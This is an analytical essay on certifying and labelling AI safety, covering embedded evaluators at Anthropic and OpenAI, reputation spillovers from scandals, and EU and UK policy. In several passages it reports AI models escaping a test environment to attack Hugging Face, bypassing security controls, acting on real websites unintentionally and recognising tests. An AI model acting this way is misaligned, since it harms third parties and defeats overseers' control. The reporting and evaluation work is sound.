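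Sébastien Houde's *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (2018) found that some refrigerator buyers relied heavily on the Energy Star label and paid little attention to electricity costs. Others considered the costs and ignored the label, and a third group responded to neither. In *Bunching with the Stars* (2022), Houde found that manufacturers offered clusters of refrigerators right at the certification cut-off and charged more for the certified ones. The label changed what companies made, but only up to the cut-off. If an AI label worked this way, developers would stop testing once they qualified.

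Energy Star also relied for years on manufacturers' reports about their own products. In 2010 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office applied for the label for twenty fake products and got it for fifteen, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol. The programme then began requiring tests by approved laboratories.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a certified factory to have an environmental policy, targets, trained staff and a system for correcting mistakes. An outside auditor checks that the factory has them. The standard does not measure pollution, so two factories can hold the same certificate while one emits ten times as much as the other.

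ISO 14001 certification nevertheless spread through trade. *Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) studied 108 countries over seven years and found that firms were more likely to adopt the standard if their country's main export markets had many certified firms. Large buyers such as Ford and General Motors helped by telling their suppliers to get certified. Customers can therefore spread a process standard abroad, which governments can seldom do through trading up. Much AI safety work happens during development, so it might also have to spread through customers' demands.

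It is less clear whether the certificate makes factories cleaner. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a separate study of American plants, found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than similar uncertified plants. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that the benefit depended on how seriously a plant followed the standard. Plants that got certified and then neglected the standard did no better than uncertified plants, though a customer would see the same certificate either way.

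### Why sellers look for a lenient certifier

When sellers can choose between labels, competition can raise standards but also confuse buyers, as with forest certification. Environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. The American paper and timber industry soon set up its own scheme, and European forest owners started another in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). PEFC accepts national schemes, including the American industry's, and covers far more forest than the FSC. The industry schemes tightened their rules and brought in outside auditors after critics compared them with the FSC. But a shopper who sees two green tree logos is unlikely to know which has the stricter rules.

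Even the stricter label may not achieve much. *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no significant effect of FSC certification on deforestation in Mexico. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) shows that adding an industry label to an environmental group's label can reduce the total environmental benefit, even if both labels are perfectly accurate, because some firms that would have met the strict standard settle for the industry's easier one.

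Lerner and Tirole (2006) explain in *A Model of Forum Shopping* how lenient a certifier a seller will choose. They had in mind inventors looking for a standards body to endorse their technology. Suppose a product's value to its buyer, net of price, is equally likely to be anything from −12 to +6. The average is −3, so nobody buys without a certificate. A certifier that cared only about buyers would pass only the one in three products with a net value above zero.

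Sellers would prefer a certifier that passes every product worth more than −6 to buyers, or two in three. Products with its certificate are worth zero on average, so buyers are just willing to buy them, although half will do them more harm than good. If the certifier were any more lenient, buyers would ignore its certificate. Sellers therefore choose the most lenient certifier that buyers will still believe.

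Now suppose a famous brand makes each product worth 3 more to the buyer, so that the range is −9 to +9. The average is then zero, which is enough for buyers to buy, so the company can use a certifier that passes everything. Lerner and Tirole find that, in general, sellers with attractive products choose more lenient certifiers, while sellers with less attractive products have to accept stricter scrutiny or offer customers better terms. Qoros, for example, needed a Euro NCAP rating more than Mercedes did. By the same reasoning, the best-known AI developers have the least commercial need for a strict safety label.

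The model assumes that buyers know how lenient each certifier is. If they don't, sellers can choose an even more lenient one that checks almost nothing. A government that certifies its own country's exporters also has a motive to be lenient, because it wants them to sell.

### AI certificates, toolkits and report cards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is similar to ISO 14001 but covers AI. An auditor checks that a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses the effects of its systems and keeps records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a yearly check. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon hold certificates for some of their services. The standard covers a company's management system and doesn't require auditors to measure how often a model helps with an attack. Customers therefore learn that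 the company has a procedure for deciding which risks to accept, but not which risks it accepted.

Singapore's AI Verify runs technical tests of a model's fairness, robustness and explainability, and includes a checklist on how the company manages the system. The government released it as a pilot in 2022 and later made the software free for anyone to use. A companion toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests language models. But companies normally run these tests themselves and there is no pass mark, so a good report mainly shows that a company could choose suitable tests and do well on them. In 2025 the foundation in charge of AI Verify ran a pilot that paired companies using AI with outside specialists, which is closer to independent testing.

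Under the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies started in 2023, companies describe how they manage AI risks, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes their answers. The framework involves no outside testing. Goldman (2026), in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, welcomes a common framework because countries define risk and transparency differently. Goldman is an executive at Salesforce, a software company that was among the first to submit a report. Published answers make it easier to catch a company in a false statement later, but a company that tests badly can still look as good as a careful one if it writes well.

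Scorecards make comparison easier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, has outside experts grade the leading developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to control AI that might exceed human abilities. The graders rely mostly on published policies and companies' answers to questions, and partly on model test results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a group led by Stanford University, grades only what developers disclose. Both indexes can publish a bad grade without the company's permission, which is an advantage over a certificate that a company orders and pays for.

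Nobody has shown that a developer with a C+ causes fewer accidents than one with a D. Euro NCAP's star ratings have been checked against hundreds of thousands of recorded crashes, but no comparable record links harm to particular AI models. Such a record would be difficult to build because serious accidents are rare and models change every few months. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites an international panel's conclusion that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. Models also often recognise when they are being tested, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), so their scores predict less about how they behave in use. Volkswagen created the same problem deliberately with software that detected emissions tests.

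### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to see an AI model mainly when it was finished. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing this late misses some of the worst dangers, because developers use models internally long before selling them and because safety also depends on how the company monitors them. Apollo's example is an attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before a tester would have received the final version.

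In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Evaluators with that access can examine both the product and the developer's practices, a combination that none of the other AI schemes covers.

Anthropic began an arrangement in October with METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

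The first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know the conclusions and know that evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows. Anthropic's reason is fair if the information would intensify the race, but a company could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing.

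OpenAI's programme started in November with four organisations and tighter limits. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review how OpenAI tests models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused.

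Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but judges that it falls short of the September promise.

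NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not already approved.

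The four organisations do different jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR, which will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Such work may well make models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to certification.

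Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also published its own list of what outside assessors should examine and principles for their work. By contrast, carmakers do not choose Euro NCAP's crash tests. One of OpenAI's principles gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish, which is normal when publication could help an attacker.

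Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies can also make ratings less believable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Nguyen points out that AI companies have often paid the organisations that review them, and have hired away reviewers with better pay and shares. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company soon has a reason to judge it leniently. Nguyen proposes that the companies pay into an independent fund for evaluators, similar to the common fund in the Gujarat experiment, and that Congress authorise a body to certify evaluators and enforce standards.

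At present a developer can also refuse to have a model tested before release. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Once a model is on general sale, anyone can buy access and test it, as Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer, but this isn't possible with a model that a company keeps for itself or for selected customers.

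None of these arrangements gives the buyer a rating. A hospital cannot compare METR's report on research at Anthropic with Transluce's review of deception tests at OpenAI, because they cover different questions. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar complaint about inconsistent methods and added that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. The closest thing to a common test took place in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from marked exceptions, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Repeating that exercise every year, with a published scale, would give buyers something closer to a crash-test rating for cars.

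### Whether AI labels change users' trust

A label can raise trust in AI even if the user knows little about the test. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and interviewed 12 others. A label increased people's stated trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially where more was at stake. The interviews suggested that labels eased worries about privacy and data more than doubts about how well the AI worked.

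Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In Seal We Trust?* that trust seals generally made no difference to how much participants trusted an AI system, but did raise trust among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals that verified the system itself, although they understood these least.

Both studies recorded what people said about AI systems in an experiment, and neither measured what a hospital or a bank would pay. The second finding suggests that when a government wants to sell AI on trust, its label may win over buyers who already respect its regulators before anyone has checked whether the test predicts harm. If buyers distrust the government, a better test may not help. The Chinese carmakers faced that distrust and used a European test instead.

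## How one firm's failure damages a country's other exporters

When customers lose confidence in one exporter, they may also turn away from blameless firms from the same country. Economists call it a reputation spillover when one firm's conduct changes demand for another's products. If spillovers are large, a country has a commercial reason to restrain its worst firms. Researchers have measured spillovers after scandals at Volkswagen and in the Chinese dairy industry.

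### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 500,000 diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. The cars emitted far more on the road than in the test. Volkswagen admitted it two days later, and its chief executive resigned within a week. Nobody had accused BMW or Mercedes-Benz of cheating. The West Virginia University researchers who first revealed the problem through road tests had also tested a BMW, which passed.

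In *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023), Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues used the scandal to estimate what other German carmakers lose when one cheats. They first compared American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and the small-car brand Smart with sales of non-German brands, and left out Volkswagen and its sister brands Audi and Porsche. Sales in the two groups had grown at similar rates before the scandal. Afterwards, growth at the three German brands fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the others. The relative fall was still 8.4 points when they excluded diesel cars, so a general dislike of diesel can't explain it on its own.

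This comparison can understate the harm to the reputation of German cars, because the scandal also sent BMW new customers. People who had planned to buy a Volkswagen still needed a car, and for many of them the closest alternative was another German one. Suppose a dealer normally sells 100 BMWs. If 35 buyers stay away because of the scandal and 11 former Volkswagen customers arrive, the dealer sells 76. If 35 had arrived, the dealer would still have sold 100, and total sales would not have shown any harm to BMW's reputation. Non-German brands also gained some of Volkswagen's customers, so their sales don't show exactly what would have happened without the scandal.

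To separate the two effects, Bachmann and colleagues built a model of how American households choose cars. Each household picks the car it values most, given the price, weight, power and fuel economy, and households' tastes depend on their income, age and size. The model let households' valuations of Volkswagen's cars, other German cars and diesels change after the scandal. It relied on a survey of new-car buyers that recorded which other car each household had most seriously considered. These second choices indicate which cars Volkswagen's customers would probably buy instead.

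The researchers estimated that the scandal reduced the value buyers placed on a Volkswagen by $3,057 on average, and on another German maker's car by $2,057. They then simulated the American market of 2014 with and without each change, holding prices fixed. The results for BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart together were:

| | Cars a year | Change in sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to their reputation (the spillover) | −244,607 | −34.6% | −$11.2 billion |
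| Buyers leaving Volkswagen | +77,342 | +11.0% | +$3.4 billion |
| Change in demand for diesels | +1,300 | +0.2% | +$0.1 billion |
| Net effect | −165,965 | −23.5% | −$7.7 billion |

Brands from other countries gained less than 1 per cent from Volkswagen's lost customers. The firms that shared Volkswagen's reputation were also its closest competitors. This overlap is probably common, so simple sales figures may often understate a spillover.

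There is little sign that buyers suspected BMW and Mercedes-Benz of cheating too. Google searches for Volkswagen soared, while searches for the other two stayed within their normal range. On Twitter, negative comments about Volkswagen rose sharply. The other German brands got no more negative comments than before, but the share of positive ones, which had averaged 12.3 per cent in August, fell by 3.5 percentage points. Americans seem to have become less enthusiastic about German cars without accusing the other makers of wrongdoing.

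The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The main model's spillover estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a version that summarised each car's features differently gave a larger, significant estimate. The model also estimates a net loss more than twice the gap in sales growth in the simpler comparison. Discounts may explain some of that difference, because the data contain list prices rather than the prices people paid.

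The estimates also changed a great deal as the researchers revised their work. One of them gave earlier figures in INSEAD Knowledge's *How the Volkswagen Scandal Turned ‘Made in Germany’ Into a Liability*. In those figures, the spillover cost the other German carmakers $26.5 billion, they gained $22 billion from former Volkswagen customers, and their net loss was $5.2 billion. Both versions show a net loss, but the 34.6 per cent figure is a rough estimate.

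### Contaminated milk from China

In September 2008 the public learned that infant formula from the Chinese company Sanlu contained melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk appear richer in protein. Inspectors soon found melamine in other companies' products. Six infants died, and thousands more needed treatment for kidney stones. China's exports of milk powder fell from around 15,000 tons that September to 48 tons in October, according to industry association figures reported by Just Food.

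*Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) combined Chinese customs records with the official inspection results. Relative to the national trend, export revenue at contaminated firms fell by 84 per cent. Firms with clean products lost a little over half of their export revenue, a fall 64 per cent as large. About twenty importing countries and blocs banned Chinese dairy products, including the EU, which kept its ban until 2015. But the researchers found similar losses when they excluded the places with bans, so buyers also avoided Chinese dairy products where governments had not banned them. China's other food exports showed no clear fall.

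The dairy firms that government inspectors cleared did no better abroad than uninspected firms, although the estimates for cleared firms have wide margins of error, so a small benefit is possible. The bribery case at China's food and drug regulator a year earlier had given foreign buyers some reason to doubt the inspectors. If a government waits for a scandal before it builds a credible inspectorate, foreign buyers may not believe the results.

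Clean firms lost less where buyers knew more about who was responsible. The researchers estimated this knowledge by comparing how often people in each country searched Google for "Sanlu" and for "2008 Chinese milk scandal". Where people searched for the company relatively often, such as in Hong Kong, Japan and the Netherlands, the estimated spillover was about a third as large as elsewhere and not clearly different from zero. Chinese news reports usually listed every contaminated firm, while foreign reports usually left the names out.

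More news coverage does not necessarily help innocent exporters. *The Impact of Media on Trade* estimates that a typical increase in a country's exposure to news of the scandal reduced the perceived quality of Chinese milk by the equivalent of at least $4. Clean exporters needed reports that named the guilty firms, but many foreign buyers read only that Chinese milk was dangerous.

Bai and colleagues also found that new exporters were more vulnerable than established ones. Exporters were also more vulnerable where milk producers and processors were separate companies with fragmented links between them. A new software company that builds its product on another developer's AI model has both weaknesses. Most foreign customers don't know its name and may be unable to tell whether a fault in the model affects its product.

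In both scandals, the spillover to other firms was about two thirds of the direct damage. For cars, the spillover was $2,057 per car, compared with direct damage of $3,057. For dairy exports, it was 64 per cent of the direct damage. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the car figures measure how much buyers value a car and the dairy figure measures sales. Economists are also more likely to study scandals that looked large from the start, so ordinary failures may do much less harm to other firms.

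### When a regulator loses its standing

Matheny gave aviation as an example of an industry in which safety helped America to lead. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people and damaged the standing of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In both, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees, and other countries had largely relied on its judgement.

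China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash. Britain, the EU, Australia and Singapore followed a day later, while the American regulator still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It reversed its position on 13 March. European regulators cleared the aircraft in January 2021 after their own review, about two months after the Americans. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, so its caution may have been partly political, but politics is a poor explanation for why Britain and Australia grounded the aircraft.

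Boeing's case shows that a whole industry can depend on one regulator's credibility. Boeing had been able to use American approval to enter other markets. When foreign officials stop accepting that approval, every manufacturer that relies on it can face more tests and longer delays, however careful it has been. A government that certifies AI models would expose all its developers to a similar risk. The case can't show how much Boeing's failure would have hurt a domestic rival, because the United States has no other maker of large airliners.

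### Policing other firms, or keeping quiet

BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart would have gained from stopping Volkswagen before it sold any rigged cars. The scandal cost them $7.7 billion a year in sales, by the model's estimate, so even expensive joint inspections might have been worth paying for. American nuclear utilities set up joint inspections after the Three Mile Island accident. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because another accident at any plant could have threatened every utility.

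A firm's motive to police others depends on its net loss, which for the German carmakers was 23.5 per cent of sales rather than 34.6. If Volkswagen's former customers had more than made up for the spillover, BMW would have profited from the scandal and had no commercial reason to prevent it. This could easily happen in AI. If two developers' models do similar work and customers can switch between them in an afternoon, a scandal at one developer may increase the other's sales.

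Even when every firm stands to lose from a failure, each is tempted to leave the policing to the others. A shared reputation can also give firms a reason to hide a failure that has already happened. A carmaker that reports a domestic competitor's cheating starts a scandal that will hurt its own sales. For example, the scandal might cost the carmaker $100 million now, or $200 million if someone else uncovered it later, after more cheating. Staying silent would then cost less on average if the chance of later discovery were below 50 per cent. The guilty firm usually has even more to lose from exposure. American academics and regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating, and German authorities opened their fraud investigation only afterwards.

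Firms that work closely together may also agree to do less than they could. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for colluding with Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. This case was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's cheating software. Daimler paid no fine because it had told the Commission about the arrangement. A safety regulator could likewise reduce the penalty for the first firm to report a problem. It could also require firms to report serious incidents, as the EU now does for the most powerful AI models, so that an honest developer is not the only one with a published list of failures.

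### Who gets the blame when an AI system fails

People appear to generalise more readily from one AI system to others than from one human to others. In an experiment with 720 people, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that a chatbot's immoral act made participants think worse of chatbots in general as well as of that one. A human assistant's immoral act also affected views of human assistants, but the researchers concluded from two experiments that people judged AI more harshly as a group. In 13 studies of AI in public services, such as allocating benefits, with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung's *Algorithmic Transference* (2023) found that people generalised more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a human's, apparently because they saw AI systems as more alike.

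Both papers compared AI with humans rather than one country's AI with another's, and recorded opinions rather than purchases, but they suggest that much of the blame for an accident could fall on AI as a whole. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines what companies disclose about AI risks, quotes a related warning from Microsoft that bad data practices by "Microsoft or others" could make customers less willing to accept AI. Companies disclose remote risks too, so the warning doesn't show how likely Microsoft thought this was.

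An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 also created a political problem for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and that for several days nobody at OpenAI knew about the escape. Within days, companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI's models were not open-weight, but safety advocates feared that open-weight models, perhaps three to six months behind, would soon be capable of the same attack and would be much harder to control.

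In September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service. Some of the websites involved belonged to governments and universities. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*, accused the company of being slow and evasive, though Marcus is a longstanding critic of the industry. In October Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies.

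By November, *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) was describing a collapse of trust in AI generally, which it blamed on political setbacks, financial turmoil and leadership scandals as well as safety scares. In September, Nguyen wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that mistrust of AI had reached an all-time high, but that businesses were still exploring open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Neither article says whether customers left OpenAI or Anthropic because of the incidents.

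No published study appears to have measured how the disclosures affected demand. Opinion polls are a weak substitute, because people can distrust AI and keep using it. Even sales figures could mislead, because the market is growing fast enough to hide lost sales. If a developer's sales rose by 45 per cent after an incident but would otherwise have risen by 60 per cent, it lost about 9 per cent of its potential sales.

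A study like the one of Volkswagen could help show whom customers blamed. If they blamed only OpenAI, other developers should have gained, and American ones at least as much as foreign ones. If they blamed American AI, Google should have done worse than Mistral or the Chinese developers. A slowdown at all of them would point to distrust of AI itself, although the financial turmoil could also have caused the slowdown. Anthropic would be a poor comparison because it soon had incidents of its own to disclose.

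If buyers blame all AI equally, no country gains an advantage by being safer. Preventing accidents still has some commercial value, but each country gets only a share of that value. Suppose an accident would reduce world sales of AI by $100 billion, with every developer losing the same proportion of its sales. A country with 40 per cent of the market saves its own industry $40 billion by preventing the accident, and a country with 2 per cent saves $2 billion. Both pay the full cost of their own safety rules, so the smaller country has much less commercial reason to adopt them. An international minimum standard would suit both better than national rules alone, because it would also reduce the risk of accidents in other countries.

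Nationality would probably matter more if the failure involved a government. If customers learned that a state had secretly read data held by one of its AI companies, they would have good reason to suspect other companies subject to the same laws. National advertising could have a similar effect. If a government teaches foreign buyers to think of its AI companies as a group, those buyers may blame the whole group when one company fails. In 2014, a Volkswagen commercial told Americans that the world's best cars came from Germany. When the company's emissions scandal broke the following year, American print coverage of "German engineering" rose fivefold.

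## What governments have done to sell AI on trust

The European Union, Britain, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, the United States and China have presented trust as a reason to buy their AI or AI services. A government can easily make this claim, so what its own companies ask for is more revealing. In McQuade and colleagues' model, exporters earn more once a national quality floor binds them all, so they should want one. The EU is the hardest test of that prediction. It made the claim early and passed a broad law to support it, and European companies then had to decide whether to defend the law.

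### Europe's promise of a competitive advantage

In April 2019 the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes the Commission's vice-president, Andrus Ansip, saying that ethical AI could "become a competitive advantage for Europe". The Commission hoped to build on Europe's reputation for safe, high-quality products, according to the summary in the AI Standards Hub's *Building trust in human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019). Europe's AI industry had already fallen behind those of the United States and China, so the Commission was looking for a selling point other than technical leadership.

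The guidelines were voluntary, but the AI Act, in force since August 2024, turned many of the same ideas into law. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI in medical devices. The seller must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and ensure the system is accurate and secure. Many European vendors sell such specialised products, so these duties were probably the part of the Act most likely to give them something to advertise.

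The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published a law postponing them, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Systems for uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. But the same law bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and leaves the main duties for general-purpose models in force.

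The delay also lets some products escape the duties for much longer. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without extra certification as long as the design stays the same, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A recruitment program that first goes on sale on 1 December 2027 could therefore stay on the market unchanged for years, while an identical program launched two days later would have to comply. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warns that companies have an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations. (Systems for public authorities have to comply by the end of 2030 in any case.)

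This also weakens the reputation argument, because buyers can't assume that every European product meets the minimum standard. For some years after 2027, a foreign buyer of European recruitment software will have to ask when the product first went on sale.

### Who asked for the delay

American technology companies did most of the early lobbying against the EU's AI Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. On 3 July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies and associations joined them, asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which published the letter, now lists nearly 60 signatories. They include companies that sell AI, such as Mistral, Black Forest Labs and ElevenLabs, along with Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and Carrefour.

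The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" rules, which they thought would hold back European AI developers and the industries that use AI. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models too, since the Commission had not yet published the code of practice. They said they were committed to trustworthy AI and counted Europe's "regulatory guardrails" among its advantages, but they did not argue that the Act would win them customers.

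DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, made a narrower request in the joint letter *Help Europe Lead in AI*. It asked for a delay until at least August 2027, and in any case until six months after the standards and guidance were ready. At the time, only 15 of the 45 technical standards had appeared, and only eight of the EU's 27 member states had named the authorities that would police the market. The association argued that large companies could pay lawyers to deal with the uncertainty, while small firms had to guess what compliance meant or stop developing their products.

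In February 2026, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) urged lawmakers to postpone the duties quickly and then take more time to reconsider the structure of the Act. It said makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software were struggling with the high-risk categories and with overlapping product assessments.

The US government also applied pressure, with Vice President JD Vance attacking Europe's "excessive" regulation in February 2025, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). In June, the Commission said it might pause the law if the compliance tools were late, MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reported. In July, after receiving the executives' letter, it rejected a general delay, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, but it proposed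 one that November.

The best-organised defence of the original dates came from people who don't sell AI. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), academics, other experts and organisations concerned with fundamental rights and consumer protection opposed any delay. No comparable group of European AI companies seems to have campaigned for the law to start on time. Soares cites an analysis by two campaign groups in which businesses accounted for 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations for 16 per cent. That suggests the law's critics had better access, although a count of meetings can't show who changed the Commission's mind.

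### Whether the missing standards explain it

European AI firms would have had reason to defend the rules if a reputation for strict rules had been making them money, or if they had expected it to. But they may have opposed the rules because the standards were not ready. Under EU product law, a company that follows an official European standard is generally presumed to comply with the legal requirement behind it. Without the standard, a careful vendor can't easily prove that its product complies, and customers have no common yardstick for comparing it with a careless vendor's. Companies might therefore oppose an unfinished standard even if they would support a working one.

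This reply is good, and it fits the official reasons for the delay. The new law's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, state that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The reply also fits the small firms' letter, which tied the length of the delay to when the standards would be ready.

It does not explain everything the larger companies wanted. They asked for a fixed two-year pause and simpler rules afterwards, and DIGITALEUROPE wanted to reopen the question of which products count as high-risk. A company that expected to profit from the Act would have had less reason to ask for these changes. Some of the requests are still compatible with valuing safety. A maker of medical scanners already needs approval under medical device law, and a hospital may not pay more for a scanner that has also passed a second, overlapping assessment.

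The signatures of Airbus, Carrefour and BNP Paribas are perhaps stronger evidence against the Commission's theory, because these companies buy a lot of AI and are the kind of customer that was supposed to prefer a trustworthy European product. If they had badly wanted the assurance the Act would provide, they should have wanted it sooner. But they would also have had duties under the Act, as users of high-risk systems or as makers of products that contain AI, and they may have expected the cost of complying to exceed any benefit.

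The Act is also poorly suited to giving European companies an advantage. It covers everyone who sells in the EU, so an American vendor that complies can make the same claim to customers as a German one. Suppose compliance costs €300,000 a year, and buyers pay 3 per cent more for a compliant product. A European start-up with sales of €5 million earns an extra €150,000, which is less than it spends on compliance. An American competitor with European sales of €500 million earns an extra €15 million. European AI companies also had no head start in compliance, unlike German carmakers, who had one with exhaust limits.

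The episode is fairly strong evidence that most European AI companies did not expect compliance with the Act to earn back its cost by 2026. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if the standards were finished and buyers recognised a label. December 2027 will be a better test, if the EU keeps to the date. The standards should be ready by then, so companies that asked for another postponement would need a different reason.

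### Britain sells the checking

Britain has put more effort into selling AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying other people's AI. A British firm can check an American model for a Brazilian bank, so Britain can sell assurance without having a leading developer of its own. In November 2024 the government's technology department estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, employed about 12,500 people in that work and contributed just over £1 billion to the economy. It thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance, and many of the others were consultancies or developers that also offered it, so the figure of 524 may overstate how mature the industry is.

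In September 2025 the department followed this with a plan to set professional standards for assurance providers and an £11 million fund for new testing methods. Officials had noticed that customers could not easily tell a good assurance firm from a bad one. An audit is also a credence good, so a country that sells audits faces the same trust problem as a country that sells AI. A shared national name might help here, because a foreign bank is much less likely to have heard of a small British testing firm than of OpenAI.

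Britain requires little of this testing, so much of the demand has to come from cautious customers, insurers and foreign laws. British assurance firms therefore probably lost some business, at least for a while, because of the EU's postponement. They can advise companies that want to sell in Europe, but only bodies designated under the AI Act can carry out its official third-party assessments.

The UK government's AI Security Institute can test models before release only if the developers agree, as Anthropic's refusal showed. Private testers also need an invitation. One of them, Apollo Research, started in London and now works inside OpenAI, which makes it a small export success.

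### Singapore and Japan

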